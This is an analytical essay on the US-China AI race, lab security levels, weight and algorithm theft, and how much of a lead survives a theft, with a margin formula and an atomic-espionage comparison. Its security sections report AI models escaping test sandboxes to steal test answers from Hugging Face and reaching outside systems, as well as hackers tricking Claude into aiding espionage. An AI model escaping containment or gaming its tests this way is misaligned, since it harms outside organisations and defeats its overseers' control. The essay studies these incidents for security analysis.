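Aschenbrenner, Anthropic, and Harris and Harris disagree about whether China could stay competitive on its own. Aschenbrenner thinks stolen algorithms are the most likely way for China to keep up, while Anthropic attributes China's competitiveness mostly to smuggled or rented chips and distillation. If they are right, closing those routes would leave China well behind and give America less reason to hurry. Harris and Harris make a stronger case for racing, because they consider Chinese labs serious contenders even without espionage. They point out that DeepSeek's R1 model matched OpenAI's best publicly available model on many benchmarks in January 2025, and that DeepSeek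 had published its own methods that greatly improved efficiency. But guarding secrets would also do less to hold back such a capable rival.

The timing of security is just as uncertain. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that protecting the weights would probably take many years, but he expected AGI in about three or four. Harris and Harris reported that teams studying existing data centres had provisionally concluded that the centres could not be upgraded to the necessary standard and would have to be replaced. If security comes too late, the leader will have to either race without it or wait.

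Aschenbrenner argues against an agreement because either side could easily break it. In the 1980s America and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals because each still had thousands of weapons, so building a few more in secret would have gained either side little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that secretly restarted its programme could win before the other side reacted. This is a serious objection to a treaty that nobody can verify. But the deal he wants to offer China after an American victory would also need verification, although America would then have the power to enforce it.

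Harris and Harris say that none of the national security professionals they interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They cite Russia's violations of a missile treaty and China's refusal to discuss its nuclear build-up. They object to any deal that depends on trust under present conditions, but they want a superintelligence project to help develop chips that could verify a later agreement. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety and expects them to go best when America is far ahead. Its chief executive has since included coordination with authoritarian governments in a plan for slower development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

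Calling an agreement impossible may also help make it impossible. Deogin (2024) argues in *Against Aschenbrenner* that treating AI as a matter of national survival creates the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner says he is only describing. This is at least plausible. Edouard Harris says that Chinese translations of Aschenbrenner's essay were circulating in China soon after it appeared, so Chinese officials could read an American insider's case for beating China to a decisive weapon. But they might well have reached the same view anyway by watching what American companies built and what the American government banned China from buying.

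Even if all three conditions held, the leader would not have to develop AI as fast as it could. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America has about nine times as much AI compute as China and therefore has room to slow down. The strategy's advocates have a good case that a leader should guard its work and avoid falling behind, but they have not shown that this requires maximum speed or that no other strategy could work.

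### How bad would a Chinese lead be?

The case for racing depends on a rival's lead being more dangerous than the race itself. Bauschard objected in September 2026 that the danger of a rival's lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He was replying to Amodei, who had written that a Chinese lead would put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard answered that someone still has to build the drones and train the units to use them. America might have the best model while China had more AI at work in its factories, and it is unclear which would then be "ahead".

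Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese government. This objection is less convincing, because in the passage he quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that they could dominate democracies if they kept control. Either outcome would be bad for everyone else.

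The best answer to Bauschard is a specific capability described in Anthropic's paper, the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. Bauschard asks whether an advantage works outside benchmarks, whether its owner can deploy it at scale and whether it lasts. Mythos Preview found real flaws in Firefox, and an attacker could run many copies of such a model without building a factory. The advantage would last only until the other side fixed its software, but a few months might be enough to break into power grids or weapons systems. Bauschard himself grants that China would have a serious strategic advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that America could not detect, counter or recover from.

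The case for outright domination is more speculative. Aschenbrenner models it on the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be worth at least as much as the coalition's. But the coalition had spent those decades inventing its weapons, building them and training people to use them. A country with two years of superior designs would have the same advantage only if it could produce the weapons as fast as it designed them. Aschenbrenner expects robots to make that possible. If they don't, Bauschard's objection applies in full.

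## Can the leading labs be secured in time?

Harjas's plan to wait until labs are secure and Aschenbrenner's plan to race under tight security both require a lab that can stop a determined government from stealing its best model. If nobody can build such a lab, Harjas's plan becomes a permanent stop and Aschenbrenner's becomes a race without that protection. If building one takes ten years, neither plan helps unless AI progress is equally slow.

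### How easy is it to break in today?

In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude. They took over employees' accounts by combining a flaw in third-party software with one in OpenAI's own systems. One account gave them access to OpenAI's private repository that holds the core source code for its AI systems, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). They proposed a harmless change to prove they had got in, then stopped without reading any of the code.

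*Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that the break-in took less than 72 hours, although the team had spent the previous few months looking for weaknesses at AI companies. *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (CBS News, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded promptly. The company fixed its own flaw about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report and paid the researchers $6,500.

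RAND's SL2 should stop one capable professional working for several weeks. The breach took three people three days, which is less effort, so OpenAI's code may not have had even SL2 protection along the route they used. The comparison is rough because RAND measured attackers by the people they employ, and here Claude did part of the work. Source code holds many of a company's algorithmic secrets, so the breach is a worse sign for the security of those secrets than for the security of the model weights.

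In an earlier breach of OpenAI, in April 2023, a hacker reached a discussion forum for employees. Executives decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to TheBlaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, which relays New York Times reporting. Aschenbrenner has called the breach a "major security incident", but unnamed people at the company said the hacker got no further than the forum.

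In May 2026, attackers tampered with a popular piece of free software and infected two OpenAI employees' devices through it. The attack exposed some credentials from the company's internal code repositories, according to *OpenAI Confirms Breach After Supply Chain Attack Compromises Employee Devices*. After a near miss earlier in the year, OpenAI had begun introducing a protection that would have blocked the attack, but it hadn't yet installed it on those two devices, according to *OpenAI caught in TanStack npm supply chain chaos* (2026). Attackers can also reach labs through their suppliers. Mercor, a startup that works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a major data breach that Fortune reported in April 2026.

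Employees can also steal secrets. As Thiergart pointed out in 2025, the former Google engineer who took trade secrets to Chinese firms left with more than 500 documents on chip design, even though Google is reputed to be one of the most secure companies in the industry.

Thiergart, who works with the labs on security, said then that they did not publicly state where they stood on RAND's scale. Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that the most advanced might have begun SL4, and that some were much further behind. Some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops. SL3 should stop criminals and industrial spies, so on this estimate no lab was close to withstanding a state.

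After its own models escaped in July 2026, OpenAI promised in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* to add network and access protections across its research, test its security automatically and regularly, and monitor its systems more closely. These measures are sensible, but a company that still had to introduce them in the second half of 2026 was a long way from SL5.

Nobody has publicly confirmed or documented a case of a state stealing the weights of a leading American model. The insiders who told Harris and Harris of regular thefts are unnamed, and there is no sign that any of the intruders described above reached model weights.

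This is only mildly reassuring. A company may not notice that someone has copied a file, and if it does, it may keep quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023. When OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026 and hacked another company, none of the policies on advanced AI required anyone to tell the public or the government. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, notes that people know about the incident only because both companies chose to disclose it (Toner, 2026).

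Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese companies have not had stolen weights to work with. American agencies accuse them of distilling American models, which would be a lot of unnecessary work if they already had the weights. But a Chinese intelligence agency could hold a copy without sharing it, since a company that used it openly might reveal the theft.

### What would SL5 involve?

An SL5 attacker can probe a lab's network, recruit its employees and tamper with equipment on the way to the data centre, all at the same time. If those fail, it can try to break into the building. A lab that protects itself well against three of these can still lose its model to the fourth, which is why SL5 needs so many measures at once.

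AI Frontiers compares the buildings to the rooms in which American defence agencies handle highly classified material. Those rooms have thick concrete walls or lie underground, with armed guards at the entrance and zones where even fitness trackers are banned. The walls protect against eavesdropping as well as break-ins, because a computer's power use and electromagnetic emissions can reveal details of the model running on it. An AI project would need its own servers inside such a site.

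To trust its hardware, the project would also have to investigate where its components came from and attack its own systems in search of back doors. Making everything in the United States would be safer, but Thiergart says there is no time for that, or for replacing all foreign staff with American citizens. Labs would instead have to rely on extra safeguards that limit the damage a bad component or a disloyal employee could do. They would also need much simpler systems, because complexity gives attackers more ways in.

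Securing a lab also means guarding against theft by its own staff. A standard government background check can take months or years, and investigators may interview an applicant's friends and family and use a polygraph. Checks continue after hiring. Edward Snowden was working inside the NSA, one of the world's best-protected organisations, when he took its secrets. Afterwards, the agency required two people to approve high-risk tasks and monitored everyone for unusual behaviour.

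Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, thinks critics exaggerate how many people would have to live like this. He told AI Frontiers that most work at a lab doesn't require reading the full weights of its best model. A researcher can send the model questions and study its answers without being able to copy the weights. The strictest rules would apply only to the small groups who work directly on the best models, although Nevo accepts that most people in those groups would dislike the rules.

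This works well for weights but less well for algorithmic secrets, because the researchers who invent a method have to know it. A lab might give only fifty people access to its weights and still employ several hundred who could explain how to train the next model.

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose forecast of theft appears below, warns that foreign agents could misuse a model without stealing its weights. If they got into a lab's systems, they could run the model on the lab's own chips and use it for weapons research. He therefore wants labs to guard against unauthorised use soon after they have secured the weights.

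Serving customers may be the hardest part of a lab's work to secure. Labs earn money by letting people use their models over the internet, and Nevo says there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. Researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Decades of trial and error with encryption have shown, Nevo says, that people can use a secret key 100 million times without giving it away, but nobody has comparable experience with model weights.

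Thiergart lists as an open question whether a lab at SL5 could keep running its models for users at all. A lab could keep its best model on an isolated site for research and sell access to a weaker one. This would protect the model that a rival most wants, but the lab would earn less from it.

AI labs must also worry about their own models. Thiergart warned in 2025 that labs should treat models as a new kind of insider, which might try to copy themselves out of the lab or take over a data centre. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a supposedly sealed test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Once inside, they took thousands of actions over several days.

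This was one of several such failures. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had exploited a flaw in the infrastructure for the company's security tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had got into three outside organisations. Google's Gemini also breached three outside systems, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026).

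These incidents don't prove that a model could steal its own weights, because a lab may guard a test environment less carefully than its weights, and OpenAI's models were looking for test answers. But SL5 depends on isolation, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both mistakenly believed that their tests were isolated. Thiergart doesn't expect any system to contain superintelligence indefinitely, so strong containment could only provide time to find something better.

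### What would it cost in speed and staff?

Aschenbrenner used a 10% slowdown to illustrate how much security might slow a lab's progress. Thiergart expects a much larger slowdown if labs simply copy government practice. Secret programmes usually limit each person to the information their job requires, and Thiergart thinks this would reduce an AI lab's productivity too much for it to stay competitive. Government clearances are also too slow, because if a lab had to wait a year for each new researcher, the projects it was hiring for would be finished before the researchers could start.

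Background checks might exclude some of the best candidates. AI Frontiers cites one count in which nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China, and a government might be unable to complete checks on many of them. Some of those it turned away might go to work for the rival.

Few engineers would agree to live on a remote, guarded site. The Manhattan Project had few competitors for its scientists, whereas a government AI project would compete with rich companies. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. A rule that bound every American lab would leave engineers with fewer alternatives, though foreign labs could still hire them.

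These are informed opinions, with no measurements to support them. The slowdown also depends heavily on what the lab is trying to protect. If Nevo is right, a lab could guard its weights while most employees worked much as before. Guarding its methods too would affect nearly everyone who does research, and a 10% slowdown looks optimistic in that case.

### Is protection against a state possible?

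Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks no company has ever been protected against the most capable states. If he is right, it may still be possible, but labs have no example to copy.

People also disagree about what would count as success. Greenblatt calls security state-proof if a top-priority Chinese operation would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. By "top priority" he means one of China's three most important cyberattacks of the year, which is roughly the threat SL5 is meant to stop.

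Even this standard leaves considerable risk. If a company met it for four years, its chance of avoiding a theft would be 64 to 81%. A state also needs to steal from only one leading company. Suppose three American companies had equally good models and all met the standard. If each attack succeeded or failed independently, the chance that none lost its model within two years would be 51 to 73%. China might be unable to give all three attacks top priority, which would improve the companies' odds.

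An anonymous commenter who had worked in formal security replied that nobody could reasonably expect to protect a file in use against such an attacker for two years. The commenter thought RAND's measures didn't cover many ordinary spying techniques. Even perfect enforcement of a security policy wouldn't be enough, because the people who wrote it might have missed something.

The commenter also doubted that labs would adopt the measures. In the commenter's experience, organisations ask for a high level of assurance, refuse to do what it requires, then install something much weaker and pretend it is equivalent. The commenter argued that strong enough security would more or less shut a lab down, and a less careful competitor would take its place.

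The claim that security against states is impossible rests on one practitioner's judgement. Greenblatt's 80 to 90% is a definition, so it isn't evidence that anyone can reach it. The prediction about what companies will do is more persuasive, because it fits both Aschenbrenner's explanation of why no company wants to slow down alone and the unfixed flaws that a former OpenAI researcher described to Harris and Harris.

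Greenblatt doesn't expect labs to meet his standard when it first matters. In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, he forecasts what will happen at three stages of AI progress if powerful AI arrives soon.

| What the AI can do | Security he expects | What he expects to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the labour that goes into AI research tenfold | SL3 or lower | A state that wants the model can easily steal it, though it may not yet treat this as a top priority |
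| Outperform the best human experts | SL4 or lower | A state probably steals the model |
| Far exceed humans | Much better, partly because AI has worked on it | The lab probably keeps the model, although attackers may make an unprecedented effort |

Greenblatt would want SL5 by the first stage, but he expects security two levels lower. The break-ins of 2026 make the early part of his forecast easy to believe. The last part is less certain, because by then a rival that had stolen the second model would have expert-level AI to help it attack. It could also use the stolen model to develop its own version of the third. The leader might then protect its most powerful model and still lose much of its lead, depending largely on how much compute the rival had.

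### Does AI help the thief or the guard?

Greenblatt's optimism about the third stage assumes that AI will help labs improve their security. So far, attackers' gains from AI have been easier to see. Hacktron first used Claude Opus 4.8, which helped it find a crucial flaw but could not turn it into a reliable attack. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the researchers had a working attack overnight, even though OpenAI's defences had not become any worse.

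States use these tools too. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which hackers tricked Claude into helping them. It attributed the campaign to a group probably backed by the Chinese state. CBS News reported that the company believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

If AI can do much of a hacker's work, RAND's levels become harder to maintain. When AI can replace most of the hundred specialists in an SL4 attack, many more groups can mount one, and states can mount more. A lab that leaves its defences unchanged will then be protected against fewer of its likely attackers.

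AI has helped defenders as well. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* reports that Hugging Face's AI detection tools were the first to flag the attack by OpenAI's models. Those models had ignored the limits of their test. Hugging Face's security team then asked Claude to analyse the records of the attack, but Claude's safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. This delayed the team at a critical time. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how the team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events.

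Developers could solve that problem by giving trusted defenders fewer restrictions, but repairing vulnerabilities takes longer. OpenAI offers its strongest security models to firms that protect other organisations, and its announcement in Pipeline says that reporting a vulnerability protects nobody until someone develops a fix and gets it into use. The fix has to reach every device, because an attacker needs only one that the company has missed. OpenAI already had the right protection for the two devices left unprotected in May 2026, but had not finished installing it.

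A leading lab's main advantage is that it can use its newest model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before outsiders have anything as capable. It loses this advantage if a competitor releases an equally good model first, and Hacktron used a model from one leading lab to break into another. Early access to a model also helps more against software flaws than against spies. AI might help identify an employee whom a foreign government is pressuring, but it can't stop the pressure.

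Judging by the evidence from 2026, AI helps attackers more than it helps defenders when fixes take time to install. A lab that fixed its systems quickly and kept its best model private for a while might reverse that advantage, at least for attacks through software.

### Which comes first, the security or the model?

Better security can't protect the decisive model's lead once a rival has copied it. The SL5 Task Force is trying to have the security ready before that happens. Its roughly 40 members come from across the industry, and Thiergart leads it with Phil Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology. In May 2025, its goal was to make it possible for American labs to adopt SL5 by about May 2028, and preferably sooner.

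Meeting that target would give the labs an option, but they would still have to decide to use it, pay for it, and move their most sensitive work to secure sites. Thiergart thought the infrastructure had to be in place within one or two years and said the industry was probably about three years late. By December 2026, more than half of the task force's three years had passed. That year's break-ins involved weaknesses that a lab would need to fix long before it reached SL5.

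Piper (2026) reported in September, in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand as much of their research as possible to AI over the next two years. Zvi (2026) wrote in November, in *AI #195*, that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also might not.

If automating AI research takes the full two years and the task force finishes on time, labs will have the option of SL5 about four months before they need it. That leaves very little time to build anything, especially if, as Harris and Harris reported, existing data centres can't be upgraded and need replacing. If the automated researchers arrive in one year, SL5 will come about six months too late. A lab could still get SL5 first by delaying the model, as Harjas proposes.

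But a lab may not need to protect its model for long. Suppose it is six months ahead and wants four months for safety work, but its security is so much worse than Greenblatt's standard that a state has an even chance of stealing the model in any one year. If the risk is constant, the chance of a theft during those four months is about 21%. Under Greenblatt's standard, it would be between 2 and 4%. Security well short of SL5 could therefore protect most of the time the lab wanted, provided it was in place when that work began. Thiergart also thinks that labs can make attacks much more expensive without reaching SL5.

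The weakness in this calculation is that the risk would vary from month to month. A state would try hardest to steal the model when it was most valuable, as the former NSA officers who spoke to Harris and Harris expected China to do. Its hackers could get in years earlier, while security was poor, and stay hidden until there was something worth taking. A lab that strengthened its defences just before finishing the decisive model would have to find any intruders already inside, as well as keep new ones out.

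## How much of a lead would survive a theft?

The argument that theft makes racing pointless works only if a rival who steals the leader's model has caught up. On the day of the theft the rival has caught up in one sense, because both sides have the same model. But the rival may be able to do much less with it, and the leader is probably already training the next one. How much of the lead survives depends on how long each side then takes to turn the model into something better.

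### What a thief still lacks

A thief would probably lack chips more than anything else. Greenblatt expects a state to steal the first models that can replace human experts. He argues in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* that the two sides would then differ mostly in their compute, the time they need to adapt the model and how well they use it. He considers compute the most important of these because the AI can itself help people adapt and use the model. He also expects that the United States would steal a Chinese company's best model if that company led and kept the model private.

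Automated researchers need chips both to run on and for their experiments. In *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, the leading American company uses 6% of its compute in mid-2027 to run 250,000 copies of its best model and another 25% for experiments. A thief with a fifth as many chips, divided the same way, could run 50,000 copies and would have a fifth as much compute for experiments. Greenblatt therefore thinks export controls would have to cover the chips that run models as well as those that train them.

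A few chips are enough for some uses of a stolen model. A state that wanted a single working attack on another country's power grid would need the model only until it found one. A thief's shortage of chips protects the leader's advantage in research, but it does little to prevent this kind of misuse.

The thief also has to get the model working on its own machines, which takes time. In *AI 2027*, China steals a model called Agent-2 in February 2027, and its main AI company then hurries to get it running efficiently. Many of China's chips in the story are older and harder to work with. Greenblatt thinks the success of companies such as DeepSeek should shorten this delay, presumably because engineers who have built similar models will know how to run a stolen one.

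Know-how is harder to steal. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of atomic espionage and its lessons for AI, gives the example of research taste, the sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Scientists learn it by working with other scientists, and a spy can't easily write it down. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Russia regularly steals secrets from American AI companies but gains little from them because it has no major AI project of its own.

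Anyone who stole a model with good research taste would get that taste too. In the story, Agent-2's taste is limited. It is almost as good as the best human experts at carrying out experiments, but no better than a below-average scientist at the company at choosing them. The leader's best researchers would therefore still give the company some advantage after the theft.

Finally, the thief lacks the next model. Agent-2 lets its makers improve their methods three times as fast as they would without AI. A month after the theft they have Agent-3, which raises that to four times, and by June they are working ten times as fast. China's spies had expected that they might succeed only once, since the company would notice and tighten its security, so they had to choose between taking a weaker model early and waiting for a better one that they might never get. The story's numbers are guesses, but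 any thief who expects the victim to notice faces the same choice, while one who can stay hidden could keep taking each new model.

### Levin's example

Trevor Levin gives a numerical example of such a theft in a comment on LessWrong. He imagines a company or country, X, with an AI that can automate about 90% of AI research. At full speed, X would need four months to train a much better model with this AI, and another four to use that model to train one that is basically superintelligent. X knows that a rival, Y, has obtained the original AI. Y has a fifth of X's compute, so Levin assumes each step takes Y five times as long, or 20 months.

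If both go at full speed, X finishes after 8 months and Y after 40, which puts X 32 months ahead. Without the theft, Y would have needed another 18 months to build a model as good as the one it stole, and would have finished after 58 months, 50 months behind X. The theft shortens X's lead by 18 months but leaves almost two-thirds of it.

Levin still thinks the theft would be dangerous, because neither side would know these numbers and X would have to plan for a rival that moves faster than expected. Levin supposes that X estimates Y would need 5 to 80 months to get from the first model to superintelligence, and that a cautious X plans for 5. If the model isn't stolen, Levin estimates that Y would first need 12 to 24 months to match it, so X could count on 17 months instead of 5.

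X needs eight months to finish at full speed. With 17 months, it could give half its compute to safety work, finish in 16 months and still be first. It would also have more time to negotiate with Y. With only 5 months, it would worry about losing even if it did no safety work.

However, the ranges in Levin's comment are inconsistent. He first gives 5 to 80 months as X's estimate for each of Y's steps, then uses the same range for both steps together. He does the same with Y's estimate of X's progress, giving 1 to 16 months first for one step and then for the whole journey. If each of Y's steps takes at least 5 months, the two take at least 10. The cautious comparison is then 22 months against 10, and X can finish two months before Y even after a theft.

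The theft removes 12 months of safe planning time in either version, but the correction weakens Levin's claim that both sides would think Y could easily win. Y would win only if its steps went about as fast as X thought possible and X's went about as slowly as X feared. Both sides are trying to solve the same problems with the same model, so a step that is hard for one will probably be hard for the other.

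### A formula for the remaining lead

A simple formula, which is not Levin's own, makes it easier to see what the result depends on. Let T be the number of months the rival needs to match the leader's present model without stealing it. Let r be the leader's compute divided by the rival's, and S the number of months the leader still needs to reach its goal at full speed. The rival takes T months to match the present model and then r × S months to go the rest of the way. The leader takes S. The leader's margin at the finish is therefore:

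margin = T + rS − S = T + (r − 1)S

An immediate theft reduces T to zero. With Levin's T of 18 months and S of 8, the margins are:

| Leader's compute compared with the rival's | No theft | Immediate theft | Rival steals the next model instead, four months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times as much | 50 months | 32 months | 16 months |
| Twice as much | 26 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| The same | 18 months | 0 | 0 |

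An immediate theft always shortens the lead by 18 months, which is about a third of the lead in the top row and all of it in the bottom row. The premise that theft erases the lead therefore holds if the two sides have equal compute, but not if the leader has much more. A leader with twice as much compute would keep an eight-month lead, enough for the six-month safety delay that Aschenbrenner thinks may be necessary.

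The last column shows why a later theft does more damage. The closer the leader is to its goal, the less work remains for the rival, so the leader's extra compute has less time to matter. If the rival steals the finished superintelligence, S is zero and the leader has no margin left, however many chips it owns, although it could still run more copies. Extra compute can therefore make up for weak security early in the race, but does so poorly at the end.

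Each month of delay adds a month to the leader's margin. Suppose the lab's security holds for three months and the rival then needs another three to get the stolen model working. T is then 6 instead of 0, so the margin rises to 38 months in the top row, 14 in the middle row and 6 in the bottom row. The extra six months are a small improvement for a leader with five times the compute, but they are the entire lead for one with no compute advantage.

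The relevant compute is what each side puts into the race, which may differ greatly from its national total. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company has 20% of the world's AI compute in August 2027 and China's leading project has 10%, so the ratio is only 2. The American government has a plan to seize the data centres of the other American companies and give them to the leader, which would raise its share to 50% and the ratio to 5. With Levin's other numbers, that would increase the margin after an immediate theft from 8 months to 32.

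Anthropic cites an estimate that if America tightened its chip controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Putting 11 into the formula gives a margin of 80 months after a theft. That figure is not credible, because it assumes that all of America's compute would be in one project and that China's disadvantage would stay the same for more than six years. In that time, China would build more chips or find ways to need fewer.

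The ratio also depends on who has the better methods. Suppose the leader has only twice as many chips as its rival, but its unpublished methods get three times as much out of each one, giving it the equivalent of six times the rival's compute. It would still be 40 months ahead after losing its weights, but only 8 months ahead if the rival stole the methods too. In this example, losing the methods shortens the lead by 32 months, and losing the weights by only 18. The real difference would probably be smaller, because the rival can infer some of the methods from the weights and could use the stolen model to help rediscover others.

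The formula's weakest assumption is that a side with a fifth of the compute takes five times as long. If the speed of research grew only with the square root of compute, the rival would take about 2.2 times as long, and the margin after an immediate theft would be 10 months instead of 32. On the same assumption, a leader with twice the rival's compute would have a margin of just over three months.

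*AI 2027* gives some reason to expect such diminishing returns. In its scenario, the leading company's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, yet the company's methods improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. If extra labour adds that little, a rival with a fifth of the labour might not be far behind. But compute also limits overall progress a few months later in the scenario, and a shortage of chips for experiments would hurt the rival more. These are predictions about a kind of research that has barely begun, so the 32 months should count as a high estimate of what the leader in Levin's example would keep.

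Measuring a lead in months also ignores every advantage other than AI. A reader of Greenblatt's post asked who would win a fight if both countries had the same superintelligence and one had ten times the compute but a fifth of the drones. The leader could build the next model first and still be at a disadvantage in a war that started before it had used the model to build anything.

### What the atomic spies took

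The Soviet theft of American atomic secrets is the closest historical test of how much a thief gains. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies in the Manhattan Project passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, although they made up less than 0.1% of its staff. The material covered ways of enriching uranium, plans of an enrichment plant and the design of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Two spies supplied the bomb design independently, which reassured the Soviets that it wasn't a trick, and the Soviets copied it for their first bomb.

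The Soviet Union was slow to use the atomic information it stole. The historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that a British report showing that an atomic bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. The Soviet government did nothing with it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Later, the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had to hide the source of his information from most of his scientists, so they had to work out for themselves what he already knew.

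The Soviet Union's biggest problem in building a bomb was getting uranium. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that a trust run by Leslie Groves, the American general in charge of the Manhattan Project, controlled 97% of the world's known supply. In August 1945 the Soviets did not know where they would get theirs. By 1951 their project involved more than 600,000 people, and about half of them were looking for uranium or mining it. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947. He had the design by then, but the Soviets did not test a bomb until August 1949.

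Holloway has estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, which means that spying saved it two or three years. The Federation of American Scientists mentions other estimates of about two years. Gordin is more doubtful. In his book on the end of the American atomic monopoly, he points out that Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously that it may have reduced their uncertainty without saving them any time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* treats Holloway's figure as an informed guess but agrees with him, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. This seems right, though the spies' contribution is hard to separate from the effect of what the Americans published openly. The United States released an official account of the project five days after bombing Hiroshima, and Soviet engineers used the account as a checklist.

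If Holloway is right, the American monopoly would have lasted six or seven years without the spies. It lasted a little over four, from July 1945 to August 1949, so the theft took a large part of the lead but left more than half of it.

The stolen design also made America's control of uranium less effective. Soviet ore was poor, and separating enough of the rare kind of uranium for the simplest type of bomb would have been slow and expensive. But the ore was good enough for making plutonium, and the spies had supplied the design for a plutonium bomb. Stolen AI methods could weaken chip controls in a similar way.

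American forecasters expected the monopoly to last longer. In September 1948, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. Gordin notes that none of the forecasts he examined explicitly allowed for what the spies had taken. A government that doesn't know about a theft, or doesn't think through its effects, may overestimate how long its lead will last.

### What the monopoly achieved

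For most of those four years, America had very few bombs. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*, a declassified table, lists 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) puts the estimated need at 400. President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned in 1947 how small the stockpile was, according to someone who was in the room. A country can be the only one with a technology and still have too little of it to matter, just as an AI company could have the best model but too few chips to run it widely.

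The United States won few concessions with its atomic monopoly. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes how James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, joked to the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in September 1945 that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviets kept stalling. Molotov joked back. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that this was deliberate, because Stalin wanted to deny America any diplomatic advantage from the bomb by showing that it could not intimidate him.

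An American plan for international control of atomic energy had effectively failed by early 1947, according to a Department of Energy history. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. America, still the only country with the bomb, sent three squadrons of bombers to Britain, but the blockade continued until the following May.

America's monopoly on nuclear weapons may have helped to hold off a war in Korea. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared that America would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his own bomb would keep America out. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* therefore argues that another two or three years without a Soviet bomb might have delayed the Korean War or even prevented it. If so, the years of lead that America lost to espionage were among the most valuable.

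America kept its advantage in production after it lost its monopoly on the bomb. It had 170 bombs in 1949 and 841 in 1952, and Holloway thinks the Soviet arsenal was about a tenth the size of the American one for most of the 1950s. This fits Greenblatt's view that after a theft the side with more of the scarce input stays ahead. Holloway cites a study from the Russian weapons laboratory that found America could not have won a war with the 1,000 or so bombs it had in 1953, but could have turned the Soviet Union into a "radioactive desert" with its arsenal of 1957. By 1957 the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs too, and America's far larger arsenal still didn't allow it to dictate terms.

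### Where the comparison fails

The spies stole instructions for building a bomb, but the Soviet Union needed years of mining and construction to follow them. The atomic case is therefore closer to the theft of algorithmic secrets than to the theft of model weights, which a rival with data centres could use almost at once. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the Soviets had to find uranium, while a modern rival already has some chips and can buy or make more. In these respects, the Soviet experience probably understates how quickly and easily a rival could use stolen AI.

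A stolen bomb design also did little to speed up the design of the next bomb, while a stolen AI that can do research could help build its own successor. The leader would have the same help and, according to the formula, its greater compute would keep it ahead. But both sides would advance much faster than governments did in the 1940s.

Fast progress can also favour the leader. A bomb of the 1945 design was still a terrible weapon in 1949, so the Soviet copy was valuable even though it was four years late. AI models go out of date much sooner. If the leader needs only eight months to go from automated research to superintelligence, a thief who spends four of them getting a stolen model to work has lost half of that time.

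*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that the value of spying depends on what drives AI progress. If developers can build transformative AI by scaling up present systems, there may be no single secret as useful as the design of the plutonium bomb, and a rival that steals every method will still need the chips. If progress depends on a few ideas that are easy to explain, one well-placed spy could do far more damage.

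## Would the lead last if the weights were safe?

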